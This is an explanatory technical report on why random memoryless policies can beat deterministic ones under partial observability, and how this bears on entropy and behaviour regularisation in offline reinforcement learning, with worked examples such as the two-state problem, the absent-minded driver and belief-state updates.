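# Why random policies and entropy regularisation help under partial observability, and their use in offline reinforcement learning

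## Decision problems, policies and learning from fixed data

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from rewards how to act. The agent takes a sequence of actions in an environment, and each action brings a numerical reward and may change the agent's situation. The agent chooses actions by a rule called its policy, and a stochastic policy leaves the choice partly to chance. Entropy regularisation adds a term to the training objective that favours policies that spread probability across actions. Acting at random sometimes raises the average reward of an agent that cannot tell some situations apart and has no memory of what it has already tried, but it does not help an agent that always knows exactly what situation it is in.

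Random policies and entropy terms are common in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot experiment. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022) offered a reason for this in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*. A limited dataset leaves part of the environment unknown, so the agent is in much the same position as one that cannot see everything, and randomness can help such an agent.

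### States, observations and policies

Suppose a delivery robot works in a building with two corridors that look alike. The lift is at the left end in the north corridor and at the right end in the south corridor. The robot loses one point for every move until it reaches the lift. With a working position sensor, its task is a Markov decision process (MDP), because it sees the full state (here, its location), and the next state and the reward depend only on that state and the action it takes. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines an MDP by six items: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities T(s′|s, a) of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, a distribution over starting states, a reward function r(s, a) and a discount factor γ.

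If the robot has a camera instead of a position sensor, it receives the same picture in both corridors, and its problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The definition keeps the six items and adds a set of observations and an emission function E(o|s), which gives the probability of observation o in state s. Several states may produce the same observation, as the two corridors do.

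In either kind of problem the agent tries to maximise its expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ to the power t. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives after three steps adds 7.29. The action value Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Q obeys a recursion, the Bellman equation:

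Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy takes there, and E is the average over both. Many algorithms learn Q by treating the right-hand side as a target and moving their estimate of the left-hand side towards it. The target itself contains an estimate of Q, which causes problems when data are scarce.

The rest of this report uses two distinctions between policies. A deterministic policy always picks the same action for the same input, while a stochastic policy draws the action from a probability distribution. A memoryless policy uses only the current state or observation, while an adaptive policy may use everything the agent has seen so far in the episode. The two distinctions are independent. With only its camera, the robot could go left whenever it sees a corridor, which is memoryless and deterministic. It could toss a coin at every step,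 which is memoryless and stochastic. Or it could go left to the end, notice that there is no lift, and come back, which is adaptive and deterministic.

The literature uses several terms for the second distinction. Ghosh and colleagues write "Markovian" for memoryless and use "adaptive" and "history-based" interchangeably. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023), a survey from a formal verification perspective, contrasts memoryless with "finite-memory" policies. Older papers often write "stationary" for memoryless, though strictly it means only that the rule does not change with time.

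### What full observation guarantees

Every MDP with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that is both deterministic and memoryless. The policy needs no memory because the current state already contains everything relevant to future rewards. Choosing randomly among actions cannot do better than choosing the best one, because the value of a random choice is a weighted average of the values of the individual actions.

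If going left is worth −3 and going right −9, a robot that goes left with probability p and then continues as before has an expected return of −9 + 6p, which is highest at p = 1. When two actions tie, choosing randomly between them neither helps nor hurts. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, state formally that an agent acts optimally if in every state it takes an action with the highest value of Q*, the action value under the best possible policy. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* credits this result to Richard Bellman's work of 1957.

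Both halves of the reasoning assume that the policy's input is the state. If the input is instead an observation that several states share, a record of the past may help to tell those states apart, and a single action has to serve in all of them even if it is right in one and wrong in another. The guarantee then fails, as Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) showed with a two-state POMDP in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) proves that a memoryless policy loses nothing by being deterministic at every observation that identifies the state, so randomness can help only at observations that several states share.

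### Offline learning and extrapolation error

In online reinforcement learning, the agent repeatedly acts, records what happens and updates its policy. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent must learn a policy from a fixed dataset, usually a list of transitions (s, a, r, s′), before it acts in the environment. Levine and colleagues name robotics, healthcare, education and driving as fields in which fresh trial and error is dangerous or too expensive. The policy that produced the data is the behaviour policy, written μ. It may be a human operator, an older controller or a mixture of several, and the learner often does not know it.

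The simplest offline method is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to reproduce the actions in the data. It is stable but cannot easily do better than the behaviour policy, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. To do better, the agent has to judge actions that μ seldom or never took, which is the characteristic difficulty of offline learning. A dataset typically contains only a small subset of the possible state-action pairs. A neural network that estimates Q still outputs a value for every other pair, but the data do not constrain those values.

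Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the resulting mistake extrapolation error, where the agent assigns unrealistic values to state-action pairs it has not seen. The error then spreads to earlier actions. Suppose that in state s′ the data contain only the action "left", with a true value of 5. "Right" has a true value of 3, but the network estimates it at 9. An algorithm that assumes the best action in s′ will use the 9. With γ = 0.9, the target for the action that led to s′ becomes r + 8.1 instead of r + 4.5. The value of that earlier action is now wrong too, even if the data cover it thoroughly. The next round of updates carries the error back another step.

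Extrapolation error can be positive or negative. If the network's estimate for "right" had been 1, the algorithm would have ignored it and used the correct 5. Because the algorithm takes a maximum, it tends to select overestimates and discard underestimates, so errors that average out to zero still produce a persistent upward bias. Online learning partly corrects this bias, because the agent tries the overrated action, gets a poor reward and lowers its estimate. An offline agent cannot try the action, so it never gets this correction.

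For problems small enough to write out in full, Fujimoto and colleagues define extrapolation error exactly, as the difference between a policy's true Q and the Q computed by treating the transition frequencies in the dataset as the real probabilities. This error combines the gap between the real and recorded transition probabilities, weighted by the value of the states they lead to, with the discounted error at the next state. In an environment without random transitions, a policy that uses only state-action pairs in the dataset has no extrapolation error.

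The same authors measured the damage on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using DDPG, a standard algorithm that trains a policy network against a Q network. They gave an offline learner three kinds of data: everything an online DDPG agent had recorded over a million steps with heavy exploration noise, the data an online agent was collecting while both agents trained on it, and a million transitions from a trained expert. The offline learner did worse than the agent that had collected the data in all three cases. The second case is the most informative, because both agents used the same algorithm and the same data and differed only in that one of them chose the actions. With expert data, the learner soon began choosing actions the expert would not have taken, its value estimates diverged and it failed to learn the task.

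Most remedies keep the agent near what the data cover. *SMAC* (2026), a paper on moving from offline to online training, sorts them into methods that train the policy to imitate the actions in the data, methods that restrict which actions can be used in the target, and methods that lower the Q estimates of unfamiliar actions, an approach called pessimism or conservatism. The motive for all of these is unrelated to partial observability, which makes it harder to tell why a given regulariser helps, since it may work only because it prevents extrapolation error.

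### Entropy and KL divergence

Regularisers depend on measures of how random a policy is and how far it is from μ. The entropy of a policy in a given state is −E[log π(a|s)], the average negative log-probability of the actions it takes. With two actions and natural logarithms, a fair coin toss has an entropy of 0.693, the highest possible, a 90/10 split has 0.325, and a deterministic choice has zero. In entropy-regularised learning, the agent maximises expected return plus α times the entropy, where the temperature α controls how strongly randomness is rewarded.

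The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from μ is the average of log(π(a|s)/μ(a|s)) over actions drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. Suppose μ goes left nine times in ten and right otherwise. A policy that tosses a fair coin then has a divergence from μ of 0.5·log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·log(0.5/0.1) = 0.511. The order of the policies matters, since the divergence of μ from the coin toss is 0.368. If π ever takes an action that μ never takes, the divergence of π from μ is infinite. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Fisher Divergence Critic Regularization* (Kostrikov, Tompson and colleagues, 2021) gives a common form of behaviour regularisation, which subtracts α times this divergence from the expected Q value.

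The two measures can pull in different directions, as four policies for the same state show.

| Probability of left / right | Entropy | KL divergence from μ = 0.9 / 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 0 | 0.105 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.511 |
| 0 / 1 | 0 | 2.303 |

The policy that always goes left has a smaller KL divergence from μ than the coin toss does. A penalty for diverging from μ therefore favours randomness only to the extent that μ was random, and not at all if the data came from a deterministic controller. An entropy bonus does not depend on the data. With two actions, the entropy of π equals 0.693 minus the KL divergence of π from a fair coin toss, so the bonus is equivalent to a penalty for diverging from the uniform policy.

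### The argument in four premises

The case for random policies in offline learning rests on these claims:

1. Under partial observability the best memoryless policy may be random.
2. A limited dataset leaves the environment partly hidden, because several different MDPs fit the data equally well and the agent does not know which of them it is in.
3. Offline policies are usually memoryless, so the first premise applies to them.
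4. Entropy and behaviour regularisers supply the kind of randomness that such a policy needs.

The first premise is a mathematical result, and the word "may" in it is essential because many POMDPs have a deterministic memoryless policy that no random one beats. The second depends on viewing the problem as one in which the agent acts in an ordinary MDP but does not know which one, which Ghosh and colleagues call an epistemic POMDP. The third describes common practice in the field and does not apply to agents with memory. In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) still list the decision rule of classical offline methods as "typically Markovian", but they argue for replacing it with one that uses history. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) trained agents of that kind on 33 benchmark datasets in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline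 Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*.

In one sentence of section 4, Ghosh and colleagues write that the POMDP view of offline learning provides "post-facto justification for stochastic policies and stochastic regularization", which they call common design choices in the field, because "stochastic policies are better than deterministic counterparts under partial observability". They cite Fujimoto and colleagues and Kostrikov and colleagues as examples of these design choices. To support the benefit of randomness, they cite Singh and colleagues and *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019), which proves that entropy-regularised learning solves a certain class of POMDPs. Neither of these last two papers covers learning from a fixed dataset.

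The sentence leaves out the word "memoryless", and without it the claim about stochastic policies is not true in general. The camera robot that checks one end of the corridor and then the other, for example, does not need to act randomly. The sentence is also vague, because it mentions neither entropy nor Fisher divergence, another measure of the distance between two policies. Both appear in the paper by Kostrikov and colleagues, whose algorithm trains its policy with an entropy term and its Q estimate with a penalty that they derive from the Fisher divergence.

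The other example of a design choice fits less well. The method of Fujimoto and colleagues samples several candidate actions from a model of μ, adjusts each slightly and takes the one with the highest estimated value. Only the sampling is random, and Kostrikov and colleagues describe the result as a deterministic policy. Ghosh and colleagues don't argue separately for the fourth premise, that these particular regularisers produce the right kind of randomness, and their paper goes on to build an agent that adapts.

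## Why the best policy without memory can be random

Singh and colleagues used a two-state example to show that the best memoryless policy under partial observability can be random. An agent that can't distinguish the two states can lose an arbitrarily large amount of reward, and choosing actions by coin toss recovers part of that loss. The example countered a common hope at the time that algorithms designed for MDPs would perform only slightly worse if the agent's view of the state was slightly incomplete.

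### Two states that look alike

The states are 1a and 1b, the actions are A and B, and the agent receives the same observation in both states. The right action is B in 1a and A in 1b. The right action gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state. The wrong action gives a reward of −R and leaves the agent where it is. Suppose R is 1, γ is 0.9 and the agent starts in either state with equal probability.

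An agent that could see the state would earn 1 at every step, for a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A memoryless agent with a single observation has only two deterministic policies. If it always chooses A and starts in 1b, it earns 1, moves to 1a and loses 1 at every later step:

1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − 0.729 − … = 1 − 9 = −8

If it starts in 1a, it never leaves, and its return is −10. The average over the two starts is −9. Always choosing B gives the same average, because the problem is symmetric.

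An agent that tosses a fair coin at every step picks the right action half the time in either state, so its expected reward at each step and its expected return are both 0. Alternating between the two actions is better still. An agent that starts in 1b and plays A, B, A, B and so on is right every time and earns 10. If it starts in 1a, its first action is wrong, but it stays in 1a, where its second action is right, and it makes no further mistakes. Its return is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and the average over the two starts is 9.

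| Policy | Start in 1a | Start in 1b | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | −10 | −8 | −9 |
| Always B | −8 | −10 | −9 |
| Fair coin at every step | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, A, B, … | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Right action every time (needs the state) | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Not seeing the state costs the deterministic memoryless agent 19 points on average. The coin recovers 9 of them and alternation recovers 18.

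Singh and colleagues draw four conclusions from this problem. Every return in the table is proportional to R, so each difference between returns below grows without limit as R grows.

- Confusing two states can cost a deterministic memoryless agent any amount. Even with a lucky start it earns −8R, which is 18R less than an agent that sees the state.
- The best stochastic memoryless policy can be better than the best deterministic one by any amount. The coin earns 8R more than the deterministic agent with the lucky start. That comparison requires γ above 0.5, since a more short-sighted agent gains more from its first reward than it loses afterwards. Averaged over both starts, the coin wins for any γ above 0.
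- The best stochastic memoryless policy can still be worse than the best policy for an agent that sees the state, again by any amount. Here the gap is 10R.
- The best policy for the partially observable problem may change from step to step. Alternation earns at least 8R from either start.

Alternation is deterministic but needs memory, either a clock or a record of the agent's last action. Singh and colleagues therefore exclude it, and they concede that the only reason for the restriction is "computational economics". A commenter on *In partially observable environments, stochastic policies can be optimal*, a forum post about the same example, described the coin's role: "Randomness is one way to counter state when you don't have state."

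### Where the return peaks

The hidden state in this problem depends only on the agent's last action. After A the agent is always in 1a, whether it moved there or failed to leave, and after B it is always in 1b. The right action is therefore always the one the agent did not just take. From the second step on, the agent earns 1 if its last two actions differ and loses 1 if they match.

Let p be the probability of choosing A. Two independent draws differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so the expected reward per step is 4p(1 − p) − 1, which equals −(2p − 1)². The first step is worth 0 on average because of the random start. Adding up the discounted rewards gives

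return = −9(2p − 1)²

The return is −9 at p = 1, −5.76 at p = 0.9, −0.36 at p = 0.6 and 0 at p = 0.5, and it falls again as p drops below 0.5. In the fully observed corridor, where the robot randomised a single choice, the return was −9 + 6p, a straight line that is highest at p = 1. Here the same p applies at every visit to the observation, so the return includes p multiplied by itself and follows a curve that peaks at p = 0.5.

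The peak disappears if the agent tosses the coin only once, choosing "always A" or "always B" before the episode and keeping to that choice. Both policies have an average return of −9, so a random choice between them does too. More generally, the average return from choosing a deterministic policy at random is a weighted average of the policies' returns, so it cannot exceed the best of them. Game theorists call a single draw at the start a mixed strategy and a fresh draw at each decision a behavioural strategy. Only fresh draws can help here, because they let the agent take different actions on different visits to the same observation.

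### The absent-minded driver

Economists know the same effect from the absent-minded driver problem, described in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997). A driver on a motorway comes to two exits. The first leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and passing both leads to a motel (payoff 1). The exits look the same, and the driver cannot remember whether they have already passed one.

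A driver who always exits gets 0 and one who always continues gets 1, so the best deterministic plan is to continue. A driver who continues with probability p at each intersection gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p². The expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

A fair coin gives a payoff of 1.25. The payoff reaches its maximum of 4/3 at p = 2/3, where the slope of the curve, 4 − 6p, is zero. A driver with memory would get 4, so randomness again recovers only part of the loss.

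Even if the driver is just as forgetful, whether randomising helps depends on the payoffs. If the motel paid m instead of 1, the expected payoff would be 4p − (4 − m)p², which peaks at p = 2/(4 − m) when m is less than 2. With m = 0, the driver should toss a fair coin. With m = 2 or more, the expected payoff rises until p = 1, so the driver should always continue.

Piccione and Rubinstein saw a paradox in the example because the driver may want to change the plan on reaching an intersection. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 reaches the second intersection two-thirds as often as the first, and so should believe with probability 0.6 that this is the first. If the driver then picks a new p for the rest of the trip, the best choice is 1/3. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) denied any inconsistency. They held that a driver at one intersection controls only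 the action there and must take the action at the other as given, which leaves 2/3 optimal. In their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) called this assumption plausible but saw no compelling reason to make it the only one. Neither side disputes that 2/3 is the best plan before departure, and a learning algorithm that fixes a policy before the episode starts is in the driver's position at that point.

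### When randomness cannot help

A hidden state alone does not make randomness useful. Suppose a doctor has to choose once between two drugs without knowing which of two diseases a patient has. If the drugs have expected benefits a and b, choosing the first with probability p gives an expected benefit of pa + (1 − p)b. This is linear in p, so one of the two drugs is at least as good as any random choice between them.

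Piccione and Rubinstein prove a general version of this, which they credit to a 1957 paper by Isbell. If no observation can occur twice in an episode, every random policy has a deterministic policy that does at least as well. This is because the expected payoff is then linear in the action probabilities at each observation, so the agent can move all the probability to the best action there without lowering the payoff, and repeat this for every observation.

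They also prove a converse, that if an observation can occur twice, some rewards make a random policy strictly better than any deterministic one. For example, suppose the reward is 1 for an outcome that requires two different actions at that observation and 0 for everything else. A deterministic policy never reaches that outcome, but a random one sometimes does.

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) expresses the expected payoff of any finite problem of this kind as a polynomial. Each term is the payoff of one outcome multiplied by the probabilities of the actions and chance events that lead to it, and the polynomial is the sum of these terms. Its degree is at most the number of decisions the agent makes in an episode.

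One of their examples has two observations. The agent can choose L, C or R at the first and X or Y at the second. If l, r, x and y are the probabilities of choosing L, R, X and Y, the expected payoff is 5lrx + ry. The payoff of 5 requires the agent to choose L on one visit to the first observation and R on another, so a deterministic policy cannot reach it and gets at most 1. The best policy chooses L and R with probability 1/2 each at the first observation and always chooses X at the second, for an expected payoff of 1.25.

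Tewolde and colleagues also describe a more practical case. A company's recommendation system runs on many phones that cannot communicate during the day, and the company wants to learn which content users like. A deterministic policy would show every user the same thing, so the company would learn very little. Each phone should therefore choose content at random, even though a single company controls them all.

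An agent in an MDP also returns to the same state repeatedly, but it gains nothing from randomness. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (Müller and Montúfar, 2021) explains this by writing the discounted return of a memoryless policy as one polynomial divided by another. The numerator and denominator come from solving the linear equations for how often the agent visits each state. If the agent changes its action probabilities at only one observation, both polynomials have degree at most the number of states that can produce that observation.

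Suppose only one state can produce the observation. With two actions, the return then has the form (a + bp)/(c + dp), where the denominator is never zero. Its slope has the same sign as bc − ad for every p, so the return always rises, always falls or stays flat, and cannot peak in between. If two states share the observation, the terms can include p², as in the two-state example, and a peak becomes possible. Randomness can therefore help only if an observation recurs and more than one state can produce it. Even then it may not help, as the example of the driver with the better motel shows.

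### How much randomness

Müller and Montúfar use the one-state case to give a simpler proof that randomness is unnecessary at observations that identify the state. The result comes from *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control*, which also bounds the total amount of randomness needed. A deterministic policy has one non-zero action probability per observation. Some optimal memoryless policy has at most |U|(|A| − 1) additional non-zero probabilities in total, where |U| is the number of observations that several states share and |A| is the number of actions.

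The same paper applies the bound to a small maze in which a robot senses only the walls around it. There are ten observations and four actions, so an unrestricted random policy has 40 probabilities. Only two observations are ambiguous, so the bound guarantees an optimal policy with at most 10 + 2 × 3 = 16 non-zero probabilities. Cells 3 and 9 look alike to the robot. If it always makes the same move in both, it goes round in a loop and never reaches the reward, so it has to choose at random between east and west. It can act deterministically at the eight unambiguous observations.

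Müller and Montúfar cite a sharper bound by Montúfar and Rauh, under which some optimal memoryless policy needs at most as many actions at each observation as there are states that can produce that observation. If only two states can produce an observation, the agent never needs to mix more than two actions there, even if twenty are available.

An agent without memory may need to mix as many actions as there are states that look alike. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* gives an example with n states that all look alike and n actions, where a different action is right in each state. The right action gives a reward of 1 and takes the agent to a random state, while a wrong one gives −1 and leaves it where it is. The best memoryless policy chooses all n actions with equal probability. It is right once in n steps on average, so its average reward per step is 2/n − 1, or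 −0.5 with four states. Under a deterministic policy, the agent eventually reaches a state where its action is wrong, and it stays there, receiving −1 at every step.

In less symmetrical problems the best mixture is uneven. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2024) describes a problem with three states that look alike and two actions. The first action has a reward of −1, 0 or 2 depending on the state, and the second has a reward of −0.5 in every state. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the best policy without memory chooses the second action with probability about 0.39. Choosing between the actions with equal probability gives a lower return, as does always choosing the same one.

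The right actions to mix may also differ from the actions that are best in the individual states. In another example from *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control*, two states look alike, and each of two actions brings a large gain in one of them and a large loss in the other. A third action brings a moderate loss in both states but leads to a state where every action earns a high reward. An agent that knew which state it was in would never choose the third action, but an agent that cannot tell the states apart may do best by choosing it.

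Sinha and colleagues also give a problem in which randomness barely helps. The states are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the agent sees only whether the number is odd or even. In each state, one action gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to the next state, and the other gives a reward of −1 and sends it back to state 1. The best deterministic memoryless policy has a return of 4.02, compared with 10 for an agent that works out which state it is in. They searched over the two action probabilities in steps of 0.01 and found a negligible difference between stochastic and deterministic policies. A deterministic policy that repeats a five-step cycle has a return of 8.81, but it needs a clock.

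### Learning a random policy

Ordinary Q-learning cannot produce such a policy, because it picks the action with the highest estimated value. Singh and colleagues analysed Q-learning applied to observations as though they were states. The estimates converge if the agent explores with a fixed random policy, but the values they converge to depend on that policy, unlike in an MDP.

In the two-state example, Q-learning can greatly overestimate the return of the policy it learns. Suppose the agent explores by choosing A with probability 0.6. It then spends 60% of its time in 1a, where B is right, so B earns 0.2 on average and A earns −0.2. Q-learning converges to a value of 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2 for B and −0.2 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.6 for A. The resulting policy always chooses B, with a predicted return of 2 but a true return of −9. This is not extrapolation error, because the agent has tried both actions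 many times, and more data of the same kind would not correct it.

A learning algorithm also needs a definition of the best policy. In an MDP, a single policy is best from every starting state. Singh and colleagues show that this is not true of memoryless policies under partial observability, because changing the action probabilities can raise the value of one observation and lower that of another. They recommend measuring a policy by its average reward per step. If each observation's discounted value is weighted by how often the policy visits it, the total equals the average reward divided by 1 − γ, so the two measures rank policies the same way.

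The same three researchers then developed an algorithm that learns random policies. Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan, in *Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, repeat three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the rewards that follow each pair of observation o and action a, subtracting the policy's average reward from each. The average of these sums is the value Q(o, a). The algorithm discounts later rewards and lets the discount factor approach 1 as data accumulate.
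2. For each observation, find the action with the highest Q.
3. Move the policy a small fraction ε of the way towards that action, so that the new probabilities are (1 − ε) times the old ones plus ε for the chosen action.

Let V(o) be the average of Q(o, a) under the current policy and P(o) the share of time the agent spends at observation o. Jaakkola and colleagues prove that the change in average reward is

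ε · Σ P(o) · [max Q(o, a) − V(o)] + an error of order ε²

As long as some action is better than the current average at an observation the agent visits, a small enough step improves the policy.

The step size ε has to be small. In the two-state example with p = 0.6, the average reward is −0.04, and the values are −0.32 for A and 0.48 for B. The algorithm therefore moves towards B, as Q-learning did. With ε = 0.1, p falls to 0.54 and the average reward rises to −0.0064. With ε = 1/6, p reaches 0.5, where both actions have the same value and the algorithm stops. With ε above 1/3, it overshoots so far that the new policy is worse than the old one, and with ε = 1 it always chooses B and loses 1 per step. In an MDP, the agent can safely switch completely to the better action, because choosing a higher-valued action in one state cannot lower the value of any state.

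Jaakkola and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a local maximum, a policy that no small change improves, which they note may not be the best policy overall. No efficient method can always find the best policy unless P = NP. Tewolde and colleagues show that deciding whether any policy reaches a given payoff is NP-hard even if there is only one observation and an episode has at most three moves. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020) shows that any polynomial can be the payoff of some one-player problem with imperfect recall, and that deciding whether such a problem's best payoff is at least zero is exactly as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

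Local search can still work well in small problems, particularly if the designer knows how much randomness to allow. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* tested five families of random policies on the maze, with between 2 and 30 parameters. It used a policy-gradient method, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to raise the average reward. The smallest family used the same action probabilities at every observation and did very poorly. The next smallest, with 11 parameters, was still too limited. The other three could all represent a nearly optimal policy, and the smallest of them, with 23 parameters, learned fastest and performed best.

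Both this method and the algorithm of Jaakkola and colleagues need to run the current policy to find out how to improve it. Each change to the policy alters how often the agent is in each hidden state, which in turn alters the value of every action. An offline learner cannot run the changed policy to measure these effects, so it would have to estimate both from data that another policy produced.

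## Memory as an alternative to randomness

In the two-state example, alternating between actions works better than flipping a coin because the agent remembers its last action. An agent that remembers everything it has done and seen never needs to randomise, provided no opponent is trying to predict it. The full record grows with every step, so most methods for POMDPs replace it with a summary called the belief state.

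### The belief state

The belief state b gives the probability of each hidden state, given all the actions and observations so far. If the agent takes action a and then observes o, its new belief in state s′ is

b′(s′) = E(o|s′) · Σ T(s′|s, a) b(s) / P(o|b, a)

The sum over all states s gives the probability that the action has taken the agent to s′. The emission probability, E(o|s′), gives more weight to states that make the observation likely. Dividing by P(o|b, a), the overall probability of the observation, makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

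Suppose a factory machine is either sound or worn, and its operator sees only the parts it makes. Each run wears out a sound machine with probability 0.1, and a worn machine stays worn. After a run, a sound machine delivers a faulty part 10% of the time and a worn one 50% of the time. An operator who is 80% sure that the machine is sound should expect it to still be sound after the next run with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If the part is faulty, the operator multiplies the probability of each state by the chance that it produces a faulty part, which gives 0.72 × 0.1 = 0.072 for sound and 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.14 for worn. The probability that the machine is sound then falls to 0.072/0.212 = 0.34. A good part would have raised it to 0.82.

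Hauskrecht (2000), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, notes that in the standard model the belief state contains everything in the history that matters for future rewards. A POMDP is therefore equivalent to an MDP whose states are beliefs, and the best value V obeys a Bellman equation:

V(b) = max over a of [r(b, a) + γ · Σ P(o|b, a) V(b′)]

Here r(b, a) is the expected immediate reward and the sum runs over observations.

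### Why full memory makes randomness unnecessary

The expression in square brackets is the value of a single action at belief b. Suppose that at a belief of 0.34, running the machine again is worth 20 and overhauling it is worth 23. An operator who overhauls with probability q, and then acts as before, has an expected return of 20 + 3q. This is a straight line that rises with q, so always overhauling (q = 1) is best.

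The line is straight because q does not affect either of the two values. The belief fixes the probability of each hidden state, and the next belief depends on which action the operator took, not on how likely that action was. For a memoryless agent, the line is not guaranteed to be straight, because changing the agent's action probabilities also changes how often each hidden state occurs when the agent sees a given observation.

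*Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* describes the same contrast geometrically. The average reward is a linear function of how often each state-action pair occurs. In an MDP, the frequencies that policies can produce form a solid with flat faces, so the average reward is highest at a corner, which corresponds to a deterministic policy. Under partial observability, memoryless policies can reach only part of this solid, and that part may be curved. In one example with two states and two actions, it is a curve inside a triangle, and the average reward can be highest between the curve's ends, where the policies are random.

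*Randomness for Free* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2010) gives a more general proof that doesn't use beliefs. It treats a random agent as drawing all its random numbers before the episode and looking them up as it goes. For any fixed list of numbers, the agent's behaviour is deterministic. The random policy's chance of success is the average over all possible lists, so at least one list does as well as the random policy. The paper proves this for any goal that depends on the sequence of states, and the same averaging applies to expected returns.

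If the original policy was memoryless, removing its randomness without losing reward usually means adding memory, because the agent needs a clock to know which number on the list comes next. For the fair coin in the two-state problem, one possible list is A, B, A, B and so on, which is the alternating policy.

The theorem also requires that the agent has no opponent. Chatterjee and colleagues give a game in which the opponent sees everything and the agent cannot distinguish two positions. The opponent can defeat any deterministic strategy, even one with full memory, but an agent that chooses each of its two actions with equal probability wins with probability 1.

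### A few memory states

Finite-state controllers fall between policies with no memory and policies that keep a full record of the past. A controller has a fixed number of memory states. Each memory state specifies an action, and the next observation determines which memory state follows. Alternating between two actions requires two memory states. Hauskrecht notes that evaluating a controller only requires solving a system of linear equations, with one equation for each pair of hidden state and memory state.

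Lusena, Li and colleagues (2013) point out in *My Brain is Full* that a policy with k memory states is a memoryless policy for a larger problem, in which the agent also observes its memory state and each action also chooses the next one. A controller with few memory states can therefore benefit from randomness for the same reason as an agent with no memory. Hauskrecht credits Platzman with introducing randomised controllers in 1980 and reports that they usually perform far better than deterministic ones, especially when the controller has few states compared with the best strategy.

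Lusena and colleagues searched for deterministic policies on ten test problems, using one to four memory states on most and up to ten on one. The value of the best policy stops rising once the memory is large enough, but the searches were more likely to find that policy when they had more memory states than it needed. The extra states made each search slower.

One bit of memory can be enough to act well under partial observability. In the load-unload problem, a cart must fetch a load from one end of a track and bring it to the other, but it cannot observe whether it is loaded. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling gave the cart one bit of memory and two extra actions, to set and clear the bit. On a track with five locations, most training runs settled on the shortest possible trial, which takes nine steps. Some reached it but did not stay there.

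Without the memory bit, a deterministic cart never completes the trip, because it has to cross the middle locations in both directions but always moves the same way at each one. A cart that tosses a fair coin at each of the three middle locations completes the trip in 32 moves on average. This is the lowest average any memoryless policy can achieve, while a cart that knows whether it is loaded needs 8 moves.

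The memory bit was harder to use when the task included a second loading location that brought a punishment. One of the two algorithms, a form of policy search, still came close to the best policy. The other, SARSA, did not, because it penalised every action in a failed trial equally.

### Policies on a fixed schedule

A clock is a kind of memory that takes no account of what the agent has seen. Sinha and colleagues study periodic policies, which use a different memoryless rule at each step of a cycle of length L and then start again. In their problem with odd and even states, where an agent that tracks its state earns 10, they found the best deterministic policy for each cycle length:

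| Cycle length | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 4.02 | 4.02 | 7.48 | 6.18 | 8.81 | 7.48 | 9.34 | 8.49 | 9.61 | 8.81 |

A longer cycle can have a lower best return than a shorter one because it may be unable to reproduce the shorter cycle. A cycle of length four, for example, cannot reproduce one of length three. A longer cycle is guaranteed to do at least as well only if its length is a multiple of the shorter one's, as six is of three.

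A clock can also store information indirectly. In another example from the same paper, the agent learns at the start whether its goal is up or down, then walks along a corridor of 2n identical cells to a junction where it has to choose. An agent that remembers only its most recent observations and actions needs to remember more than 2n of them, but a policy that repeats a three-step cycle needs to remember none. In the corridor, the agent moves for two steps and waits for one. If the goal is down, it also waits for one step before setting off. It therefore reaches the junction at the second step of the cycle if the goal is up and at the third if the goal is down, so the policy can turn up at the second step and down at the third. Randomness does not help here, because a memoryless agent that guesses at the junction scores 0 on average whatever probabilities it uses.

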